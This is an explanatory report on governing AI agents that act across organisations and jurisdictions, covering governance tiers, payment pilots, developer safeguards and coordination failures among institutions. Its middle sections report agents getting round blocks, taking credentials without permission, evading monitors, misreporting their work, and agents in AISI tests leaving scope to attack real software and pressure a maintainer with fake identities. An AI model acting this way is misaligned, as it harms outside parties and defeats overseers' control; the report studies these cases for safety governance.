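# Governing AI agents that act across organisational and legal boundaries

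## AI agents, organisational boundaries and levels of governance

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Companies first used agents on their own code and documents. Agents now also buy goods, request quotes, retrieve data and run programs in other organisations' systems. Some of these organisations are in other countries, and some never agreed to this use of their systems. Governing agents across organisational and legal boundaries means deciding who can set rules for these actions, who can see and stop them, and who is accountable for the results.

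*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a plain-language summary of a longer study from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that most work on agent safety starts with the single agent. It is an open question whether good behaviour by each model and good safeguards in each company also address problems that arise between companies.

### The parts of an agent and the parties around it

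The longer study is *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), from Australia's Gradient Institute. It divides an agent into three parts. The model does the planning and reasoning. The harness is the software that runs the loop, turning the model's output into actions and feeding the outcomes back to the model. It can also hold checkpoints where the agent has to wait for a person's approval. The scaffold is more software that gives the model particular tools, a memory or access to outside services. A chatbot that answers a question and stops has no loop, so it is not an agent in this sense.

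In a hypothetical example, a bicycle maker in Germany tells its purchasing agent to buy 2,000 sets of brakes for at most 60,000 euros, with delivery by the end of March. The agent's model decides to get quotes, and the harness sends a query to an online marketplace whose operator is in Singapore. The reply comes back as text. A manufacturer in Japan offers brakes on the marketplace, where its sales agent answers messages. The purchasing agent compares the first offer with its budget and asks for a lower price. After a few rounds, the two agents agree on a price and a delivery date, and the purchasing agent places the order.

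The bicycle maker is the agent's deployer, the organisation that puts it to work and sets its permissions. It is also the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. Different parties can hold these roles. When someone shops through an agent that OpenAI runs, the shopper is the principal, while OpenAI does most of what a deployer does. The user is whoever types the instruction, which at the bicycle maker is an employee in purchasing. The developer is the company that trained the model, quite possibly one that none of the three firms can influence. If a vendor runs the agent for the bicycle maker, Reid and colleagues treat the two firms as jointly deploying one agent, since there is still only one agent on that side of the deal.

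From the German side, the Japanese manufacturer and its agent are the counterparty. The marketplace is the platform, which sets the terms of participation and runs the systems in which the agents interact. Customs offices, regulators, courts and other public authorities in three countries may each have some control over part of the order, but none governs all of it.

### Two kinds of boundary and three ways across

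The organisational boundary lies where a deployer's right to give instructions and read logs ends. The bicycle maker can inspect every step its own agent took, but it cannot see how the manufacturer configured the sales agent or what was in that agent's context when it promised a date. Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation has its own logs, identity systems and monitoring, which are not connected to other organisations' systems by default. They add irreversibility as a second difficulty. A company can undo a mistake in its own database, but once its agent has committed to an order or sent data to another firm, reversing that action requires the other firm's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or a court, all of which work at human speed.

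The legal boundary lies where one set of rules and courts gives way to another, which is often not where the organisational boundary lies. Two firms in the same street have only an organisational boundary between them, while a single corporate group can span several jurisdictions. iProUP's *JPMorgan prueba agentes de IA que hacen pagos y cambian divisas* describes a test in which the American bank JPMorgan and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card simulated such a group. When the Frankfurt subsidiary's account fell below 4.5 million euros, an agent had to top it up with pounds from the London subsidiary, moving money between two jurisdictions within the group. In the brake order, the German and Japanese firms face both boundaries.

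A boundary crossing is an action by an agent that takes effect in systems, or under laws, that its principal does not control. This can happen in three ways.

The orderly way for an AI agent to act across an organisational boundary is under terms both sides have accepted, such as a contract, a marketplace's conditions or the rules of a card network.

An agent can also cross an organisational boundary by chance, without anyone breaking a rule. For example, an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, or a browser that acts on its owner's behalf, might use a service chat that a retailer built for human customers. Reid and colleagues warn that a deployer may classify such a chat as an "internal system" when an agent it does not govern has become part of it.

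Some platforms have started to set explicit terms for AI agents. According to the Polish article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, Walmart announced in October 2026 that each agent would get its own profile on the customer's account and that customers would approve every purchase by default. Walmart also said it would block agents that break its rules. The same article reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent. JPMorgan keeps outside agents away from its retail customers' accounts, as iProUP also reports.

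The remaining way an agent can cross an organisational boundary is unauthorised entry, where it gets into a system whose owner has not let it in, as agents did in several incidents in 2026. This is less distinct from a chance encounter than it seems. An agent that comes across a shop with no policy on agents is merely an unexpected visitor, but if the shop blocks it and it returns under a different identity, it is arguably an intruder.

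### Three levels of measures

Model-level measures shape, test or limit the model's own behaviour, through training, written rules and evaluations. They go wherever the model goes. Internal safeguards are what one organisation places around agents in its own systems, such as permissions, isolation, monitoring and review. Institutional measures are rules, duties and shared infrastructure that bind or serve more than one organisation. Most familiar measures are easy to place:

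| Measure | Who can apply it | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a model to ask when an instruction is unclear | Developer | Model-level |
| Cutting the list of tools an agent can call | Deployer | Internal safeguard |
| Saving checkpoints, so that a task can return to its last good state | Deployer | Internal safeguard |
| Fixing in the marketplace's terms what "delivery" means | Platform and participants | Institutional |
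| Capping what an agent may spend | Deployer sets the cap, payment network enforces it | Internal safeguard and institutional |

The spending cap shows why it is useful to distinguish between levels of governance. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes such a cap in Agent Pay for Machines, a product Mastercard introduced in June 2026. A business issues credentials to its agents and sets limits on what they may buy and for how much, and Mastercard's system enforces those limits at the moment of payment. The merchant can see which business the agent is acting for, and each transaction leaves a record that an auditor can check. In a pilot in Singapore, an agent bought digital services within limits set by a business.

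If the bicycle maker enforces the 60,000-euro cap only in its own harness, a bug in the harness or an attacker who has taken over the agent might bypass it. A payment network can refuse a charge above the cap even if the agent isn't working properly. But the network handles only payments, so it won't detect that the agent has revealed the maker's maximum price to the supplier, or that the brakes don't fit.

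Other measures also work at two levels, within one organisation and across a marketplace. A deployer can put a circuit breaker on its own agent, a hard limit on how many actions it takes in a given time. Reid and colleagues compare this to the lowest layer of circuit breakers in financial markets. A marketplace can also have a circuit breaker, which trips when many firms' agents start moving prices in step. Neither firm in the brake order could build the marketplace's breaker alone, because neither sees enough of the traffic.

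### The three governance tiers

Reid and colleagues sort interactions between agents into three tiers, according to the minimum common governance that binds any two agents taking part. One agent may operate in all three tiers in an afternoon. The purchasing agent queries the company's own inventory agent about how many brakes are left, negotiates on the marketplace, and then follows a link to an unknown party's website to compare prices.

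Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys and controls every agent involved. It sets their goals and permissions, sees all the logs and can halt any agent, although failures still occur.

Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept a shared framework. Its two layers are an agreement, which can cover obligations, liability and how to settle disputes, and infrastructure, such as common message formats, an identity system and monitoring across all participants. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems, because a shared framework connects them. The participants may write the framework together, or a mediator such as a marketplace may set it. The brake order belongs in this tier as long as both firms have accepted the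 marketplace's terms.

A deployer whose agent interacts with another firm's agent keeps full control of its own. It can filter its agent's inputs and outputs, and restrict the agent's permissions to limit the damage if it is compromised. The deployer cannot inspect the other firm's agent or test the two together unless the framework provides for that or the other firm agrees.

In *open environments* there is no common authority. The deployer cannot assume that it knows whose agent it is dealing with, or even that the other side is an agent. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as possibly hostile, however helpful it seems at first, and they see two ways to operate:

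- Lock the agent down. It gets few tools, a narrow goal and a fixed procedure. The Australian hardware chain Bunnings has a customer-facing agent, Buddy, that they give as an example of a task this suits. The price is that the agent can do much less.
- Leave the agent broad powers and have it look for counterparties that follow the same voluntary standards. They call this polycentric governance, meaning that several independent authorities operate in one domain. It needs identity registries and reputation systems that outsiders can rely on, and these are still largely immature.

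The deployer keeps some controls in either case. It can decide which unfamiliar parties its agent may deal with and for how much money, make the agent treat output from outside tools as untrusted, set hard limits on the rate of actions, and withdraw when something looks odd. It no longer has any say over the rest of the environment, except through a seat in the bodies that write the standards.

The scheme is useful but has two weak spots. Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, which is hard to square with their own warning about chance encounters. A shop that opened a chat window for human customers made no decision about agents, yet it may be in an open environment. A deployer therefore has to keep checking who is at the other end.

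The tiers also reflect organisational boundaries far better than legal ones. A marketplace's terms can bind a German and a Japanese firm equally without settling which country's courts would hear a dispute. A company with offices in two countries can belong to the first tier and hold all its own logs, even though its systems span two jurisdictions.

### How far deployment has gone

Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups around the middle of 2026 and found that planned links between agents were rare. This finding is rough, because they spoke to only a selection of firms in a fast-moving field. Companies used fairly autonomous agents internally, where staff or a program could check the output, and fairly constrained ones externally, for tasks such as reading submitted documents or answering customer queries. Even within a single company, the researchers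 had not yet seen anyone deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols.

When companies negotiate with each other, usually only one side uses an AI agent. The software firm Pactum runs agents that negotiate with large numbers of Walmart's suppliers, whose negotiators are people. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates with carriers, whose negotiators are also mostly people for now.

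Consumers have adopted agents with less friction, since no risk department has to approve what they install. Reid and colleagues found that consumers' agents were starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. Agents can increasingly make payments too. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both parties' banks recognise that an agent made the purchase. In November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for Pro subscribers in the United States. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that the user approves each purchase with a face or fingerprint check, the card network issues a substitute card number, and a record is kept of what the user authorised. The agent never sees the real card details.

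Not all shops are ready or willing to serve AI agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) tells websites to make sure they do not inadvertently block agents. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, notes that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents.

AI agents make only a small share of online purchases. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Mastercard has cited research attributing 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions, and 0.2% of their value, to agents. Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners in October, but its chief executive still called the business "very small". Mastercard's management said much the same on its third-quarter earnings call, though The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* adds that volumes were rising week on week.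 These assessments are fairly credible because both companies sell the infrastructure and have good reason to exaggerate demand. Many of these purchases need only one agent using an ordinary online shop.

Agents that deal with other companies' agents are mostly still being tested or have only been announced. In a JPMorgan and Hyundai Card test, which the companies presented in November 2026, Hyundai Card's agent asked three banks for quotes and chose the best one, and JPMorgan's agent checked the identity and authority of its counterparty before executing the trade. This seems close to the brake order, except that two of the three banks were simulated and no real money moved. JPMorgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys, had also built the agents for both companies, so the test provides little evidence of how agents from separate builders would work together. iProUP reports that a stage in which several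 agents negotiate and settle payments among themselves is due in the first half of 2027.

The Russian bank Sber has announced plans for GigaNetwork, which is closer to the marketplace in the example. Verified agents of different companies would use it to find counterparties, run tenders and agree commercial terms, according to AiF's *Цифровые контракты. Российский бизнес переведет сделки в среду ИИ-агентов*. Bank identification and digital signatures would let each side check which organisation an agent represents.

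Companies are also working together on AI agents. In November, Visa opened its testing programme for agent-initiated payments to merchants and payment providers, with more than 140 participants, according to Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*. Rival AI companies are reportedly drafting protocols so that their agents can communicate, according to PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026). As of December 2026, products already on sale could handle the German half of the brake order, but a person at the Japanese manufacturer would most likely still answer the messages.

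## What model behaviour rules and internal safeguards cover

Most of the protection against AI agents harming other organisations today comes from the companies that trained their models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September 2026, calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an extra layer. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developer and users intend.

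In the brake order, if the purchasing agent's model has learned to stay within its instructions, it should do so on the marketplace as well as in the bicycle maker's own systems, even without a prior agreement between the firms.

### Written rules and how models learn them

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in its Model Spec. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for that model, describes training in which the model works through many examples of how the rules apply to real situations. Some examples concern common sense in agents' work, and others concern prompt injection, where text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to redirect it. Training also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

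Agents' instructions also include a confirmation policy, which tells them when to stop and get the user's approval, for instance before certain messages or purchases. The purchasing agent would have to show the order to an employee before placing it. Earlier in the deal, the agent would need to resist prompt injection if a message from the seller contained an instruction to reveal the maker's maximum price. In OpenAI's automated tests of such attacks, Astra raised the defence's success rate from 96.23% to 99.79%.

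OpenAI also tests what a model does when it runs into a limit. The system card compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Situation | What counts as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A second model has blocked a command | Retrying it or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
| The work environment denies access or gives a warning | Looking for another way to do the same thing | 64% | 19% |
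| A very hard security exercise has an easier target just outside it | Attacking the outside target | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board urges agents to act improperly | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office and browser tasks, with the confirmation policy | Any unintended harmful outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI built the tests involving blocked commands and access warnings after it finished training Astra, so the model cannot have learned the answers. The results are decent evidence that the training carries over to new situations. However, these are the developer's own tests, and OpenAI cautions that a score of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

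The access warnings are the closest match to a boundary crossing, because the barrier is in the environment where the agent is working. A refusal from a supplier's server would look much the same. Astra still tried to find a way round the warning in about one case in five. Most of these cases were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the surrounding safeguards that might have stopped the attempts.

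The confirmation policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions by Sol, the weaker model, from 38.0% to 7.4% in tasks that OpenAI had deliberately made confusing. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The policy didn't reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. A purchase is an obvious point to ask for confirmation, but an agent can disclose data in the middle of an ordinary message.

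### Capability, propensity and thresholds

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do, while a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a capability test set in a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models were instructed to break in, so the result is not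 evidence that either Astra model would do so unasked.

Developers use capability results to decide how much protection a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. At this level, the framework requires safeguards even while only OpenAI's staff use the model. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach it. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that Astra might reach the level, it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

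Developers can also withhold a model based on propensity tests. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff could use it, and a period of restricted use followed.

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. According to the Astra system card, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found references to being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days to test the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

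Short reviews have a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced before wider internal use of its Mythos Preview model. The most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, when staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute thinks evaluation before deployment is still necessary, but it wants control to rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

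### Isolation and monitoring

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, whatever its model does, and is one of the firmest protections against boundary crossings. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems in the autumn of 2026 and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. Isolation suits training but not a purchasing agent, whose whole job is to deal with outside systems.

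An agent that has to stay connected needs monitoring. Inside OpenAI, a second system reads everything an Astra agent does with tools, including its chain of thought, the reasoning text the model produces as it works. If the monitor finds something serious, it pages people who can stop the work. OpenAI has added similar monitoring to all tool use by Astra agents that customers run, although this covers only the agent's side of each interaction.

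The system card gives an example of how useful that side can be. When a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret key from a running service without explicit permission and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat platform. A monitor that sees the whole conversation can detect that nobody gave permission, whereas Slack would presumably have seen a valid key and no sign of a problem.

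The example comes from a simulation in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as severe, so serious misbehaviour was rare for both models on this kind of work. However, it flagged Astra more often than Sol for looking for credentials.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. Astra puts less incriminating material in its chain of thought than Sol did, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when OpenAI instructed it to try. A monitor can still catch many highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning, but subtler misconduct is then difficult to tell from an honest mistake. OpenAI says it would soon lose much of its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour if future models continued the trend.

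### The release that OpenAI stopped

A developer can limit who uses a model, make it more cautious with users it considers risky, or keep it off the market. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but kept it off the market.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra than in the previous model. It did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these two areas.

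OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference, a very direct use of a propensity test against boundary crossings. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing tasks, and Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying in scope. The decision is evidence that a company will sometimes act on its own tests even when doing so sets back its plans.

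Outsiders can't judge how strict the standard was. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. OpenAI therefore seems to have fixed part of the problem but released the model with some of it remaining.

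Deciding not to release a model protects customers and the organisations their agents deal with. It gives less protection against agents still in development, and the boundary crossings that drew the most attention in 2026 happened while companies were testing models.

### What AISI found when agents could cross

AISI has the best outside evidence on whether models stay within bounds, though it obtained some of it by accident. In July 2026 it ran security exercises in which agents had to break into simulated networks and find a protected piece of data. It compared two simulated environments, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, and had given the agents live internet access to download tools.

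In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went outside the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of its 35, while the other five models did not do so in their combined 44 runs. These are not reliable frequencies, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, which left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

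AISI blames itself for part of this. It had misconfigured some prompts, so the task seemed impossible without going outside its intended scope. Nobody was monitoring the evaluation as it ran. The institute's general security monitoring eventually detected unusual outgoing data, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, said AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters off. That puts the responsibility on the organisation running the agents, which is only partly fair, because some agents went outside the intended scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

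AISI intended the agents to stay within the simulated network, but they had to infer this from instructions that did not mention anything outside it. OpenAI says that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI accepts that it did not specifically tell the agents not to use the open internet in this way or deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

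AISI then built a propensity test around this gap. Agents worked on a difficult security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models produced all the responses, so the agents could not reach any real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with the cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which inserts harmful code into software that others use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that it faced a smaller set of tests.

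This seems at odds with OpenAI's finding that Astra respects limits better than Sol. Skill may explain part of the difference, since the figure counts only attacks that the agent managed to complete. But skill can't explain all of it, because Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. OpenAI's tests mostly put a visible barrier or a tempting target in front of the model, whereas AISI left access open and defined the scope with a vague list.

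The Astra system card, published before AISI's own post, gives a lower figure for the unclear instructions: 60 attacks in 499 samples, or about 12%. The two accounts probably cover different sets of runs. When AISI edited the scope to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. A sentence in the task description prevented nearly all of the attacks, which is the best single result supporting the view that clear rules and a trained model can prevent most such attacks.

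In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence about real systems. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting out of scope. OpenAI's standard safeguards should also block this behaviour in the released product, so the 29.2% figure is not an estimate of what customers' agents do.

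### Laws and pledges that reach inside developers

So far, the developer has decided what to test, how to read the results and what to publish. Several laws and pledges are meant to let someone else check.

In September 2026 the Trump administration and six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In state law, Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of auditors also address the relationship between a developer and the people who check its work.

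Outside evaluators working inside a laboratory could get closer to the models than an auditor, who might confirm that a company ran its monitors and followed its thresholds. They could in principle see a model months before release, at the stage when GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match it.

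All of these arrangements focus on what happens inside a single organisation. An auditor at OpenAI could check whether the purchasing agent's model had passed its evaluations, but would have no right to see the marketplace's logs in Singapore or the manufacturer's account of what the agent did there. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) similarly finds that developers' policies concentrate on capability evaluations, deployment gates and limits on use, and neglect the capacity of institutions to respond together once prevention has failed.

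One of the few exceptions is that OpenAI has said it will recommend security controls to the outside organisations that test its models. This would have been relevant to the July runs, but a recommendation does not bind OpenAI and the testers as a rule would.

### Whether fixing the model is enough

The case for relying on developers and deployers can be put as three premises:

- Every boundary crossing is some agent's act, so an agent that behaves well does not make a harmful one.
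- A well-behaved agent refuses, or asks, when it is unclear whether it has the authority to act.
- Only a few developers train the most capable models, so it is cheapest to solve the problem there.

If these hold, institutional measures are mostly an expensive backup. Thousands of marketplaces, suppliers and public bodies would each have to build their own measures to catch misconduct that a handful of companies could have trained out of their models.

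Every crossing is by definition an agent's act, so a better-behaved model can prevent some of the harm. A model that would not deceive strangers would have prevented the worst of the July runs, however badly AISI had configured its network. But an agent's act can also be harmful because someone else made a mistake. In four incidents that Anthropic examined, Claude's operators had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Claude arguably should have noticed, but the false information came from the people it was supposed to trust. Reid and colleagues argue that failures can also emerge from the interaction between agents, beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls. This raises the separate question of whether agents that each behave well can still cause harm together.

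The claim about cost is right about developers' leverage. When OpenAI trains a model to resist prompt injection, every firm that uses the model benefits without doing anything. The claim about the number of developers is weaker. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it and run it without the original developer's monitoring. A developer's fix therefore covers only its own customers, and within months an organisation that deals with outside agents may encounter an equally capable one without the fix.

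Mengesha argues that companies invest too little in the robustness of the whole ecosystem because they bear the costs while the benefits are spread widely. Keeping an agent in scope seems to have the same problem on a smaller scale. The developer loses some of the agent's ability to finish tasks, and much of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. OpenAI accepted that loss with GPT-6.1 Astra, but nothing obliges its competitors to do the same.

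The argument depends most on the premise about asking, and AISI's September test bears directly on it. Astra tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions in 81% of cases, which neither Sol nor GPT-5.5 ever did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 27% of cases it went ahead with nothing more than such replies, sometimes after recognising in its reasoning that the reply was automated. OpenAI had taught the model to ask, but not to wait reliably for a person to answer.

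More training can probably improve that, but it can't ensure that someone is available to answer or that the answer is correct. If Claude had asked its operators in the Anthropic cases whether the systems it had encountered were real, they would presumably have said no, and they would have been wrong.

Even a quick and well-informed answer may come from someone with no right to give it. The user in AISI's simulation could not have authorised an attack on other people's software, however clear the reply. At the bicycle maker, an employee can approve spending 60,000 euros but cannot permit the purchasing agent to open a price file it has found on the manufacturer's server. The manufacturer's sales agent might agree, but the German side cannot tell from the message whether anyone in Japan authorised it to.

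The agent could treat every such doubt as a refusal, which would suit a locked-down agent. But an agent that negotiates in other companies' systems will be in doubt much of the time. If it stops whenever nobody with clear authority can answer, the bicycle maker may gain little by using it instead of an employee.

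## What a coordination failure among institutions is

A coordination failure is a bad outcome that several institutions could have prevented by acting together, though none could or would prevent it alone. Suppose a fraudster opens an account on the marketplace in the Japanese manufacturer's name and sends the purchasing agent new bank details for the brakes. The manufacturer knows that it hasn't changed banks, but it never sees the message. The marketplace knows that the account is two days old, but not that a payment depends on it. The bicycle maker has the message but sees no particular reason to doubt it, so its agent follows its instructions and pays the fraudster.

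"Could" refers to what an institution knew and had the authority to do at the time, since almost anything looks preventable afterwards. "Would" covers an institution that had the means but no duty or sufficient reason to use them. Institutions can also act together through a rule, message format or phone line they agreed on years earlier, without making a joint decision on the day.

Economists use the term more narrowly. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) studies situations in which each party has more reason to do something the more the others do it. Such a situation can have several equilibria, or outcomes in which nobody can do better by changing course alone, and often one of them is better for everyone. A coordination failure in this sense is settling on a worse one. An encyclopedia entry, *Coordination Failure*, contrasts this with the cooperation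 game, or prisoner's dilemma, which has a single equilibrium that is bad for both players. Game theorists also speak of miscoordination when the players fail to reach any equilibrium, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping into each other's way.

The broader definition covers all three situations. That makes it more useful for sorting incidents, but an institution choosing a remedy still needs to know which situation it is in.

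### Other causes of harm

If the purchasing agent ignores its instructions and breaks into the manufacturer's server, it is misaligned, and its developer is the obvious party to fix it. If an employee tells the agent to steal the manufacturer's price list, that is misuse. If the bicycle maker gives its agent an unlimited budget and never reads the logs, the loss is due to the bicycle maker's negligence, because it could have prevented the loss by itself.

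Confusion between agents inside one firm is also not a coordination failure among institutions. The bicycle maker's purchasing and inventory agents might each order the same 2,000 sets of brakes, but one manager has the authority to resolve that. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), use "coordination failure" for a similar case. In their scenario, agents running a laboratory experiment with dangerous pathogens conflict over safety standards, and the pathogens escape. This is not a failure among institutions if one laboratory controls all the agents, but it could be if several universities ran the equipment, each under its own safety rules.

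These causes often combine. A misaligned agent might break into one supplier's system, and twenty more suppliers might suffer the same attack because the first had no way to warn them. Harm can also start without any misaligned agent, as when many firms' agents together overload a shared service. The SIPRI researchers argue that agents that each pursue their goals as intended can still produce unwanted behaviour together, such as collusion.

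### Five forms

In some cases, *no one has the duty* to act. For example, a marketplace notices that a freight company's booking agent has started asking sellers for passwords, and suspends the agent on its own site. Nothing obliges the marketplace to tell the freight company or other marketplaces, so the agent carries on elsewhere. A similar gap can exist before agents go into use. The SIPRI researchers found no framework that required, or even enabled, AI laboratories to test how their agents behave with other laboratories' agents.

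*Two authorities can give incompatible orders.* After a disputed sale, a court in Japan orders both firms to preserve their agents' messages. A data protection authority in Germany orders the bicycle maker to delete the same messages because they contain an employee's personal details. An agent that manages the bicycle maker's records can't obey both orders.

With the false bank details, *the other organisation holds the needed facts*. If the purchasing agent asked the seller to confirm the change, the fraudster would answer. The agent needs a separate way to reach the real manufacturer, which the two firms have to set up in advance.

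Sometimes a precaution burdens one institution and benefits others. A delivery company could require a person's approval before its agents change bookings at ports and warehouses. Its own service would get slower, while the ports and warehouses would have fewer muddled schedules. This is a small version of the underinvestment that Mengesha describes among AI developers.

Finally, *institutions can respond more slowly than agents act*. On a Friday evening, a faulty price feed leads a purchasing agent to cancel orders with 300 suppliers in ten minutes. The suppliers' agents react by cancelling their own orders for steel and rubber. Everyone involved is willing to reverse the cancellations, but the people who can authorise this are away until Monday. Mengesha proposes that institutions tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular warning signs, including how they would reach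 the decision. In this case, the firms could have agreed to delay any mass cancellation by an hour.

One incident can involve several of these forms, but their remedies differ. A new duty to report wouldn't help the bicycle maker that received two contradictory orders, and a faster phone line wouldn't give the delivery company a reason to slow down its agents.

### Two games about incident reports

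Two firms run agents on the same marketplace, and each has just had a security incident. Each decides whether to report its incident to the other without knowing whether the other will do the same. Their decisions depend on what each firm stands to gain or lose by reporting.

In the first game, a report costs the firm that makes it 2, perhaps in staff time and embarrassment. It is worth 3 to the other firm, which can protect itself. Firm A's result comes first in each cell:

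| | Firm B reports | Firm B stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A reports | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| Firm A stays silent | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

In the cooperation game, if B reports, A gets 3 by staying silent and 1 by reporting. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and loses 2 by reporting. Silence is better for A by 2 in both cases, and the same holds for B. So neither reports and each gets 0, although each would have gained 1 if both had reported.

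Publishing a standard form for reports would not change the outcome. Making reports cheaper wouldn't either, unless they became free, because a firm gets nothing back for reporting. Promises to report wouldn't help, since each firm does best by breaking its promise.

If a firm that breaks an enforced duty to report pays a penalty greater than 2, reporting becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does. The penalty must be larger if some hidden incidents are never discovered. If the enforcer finds only one in ten, the penalty must exceed 20 for the expected loss to exceed 2.

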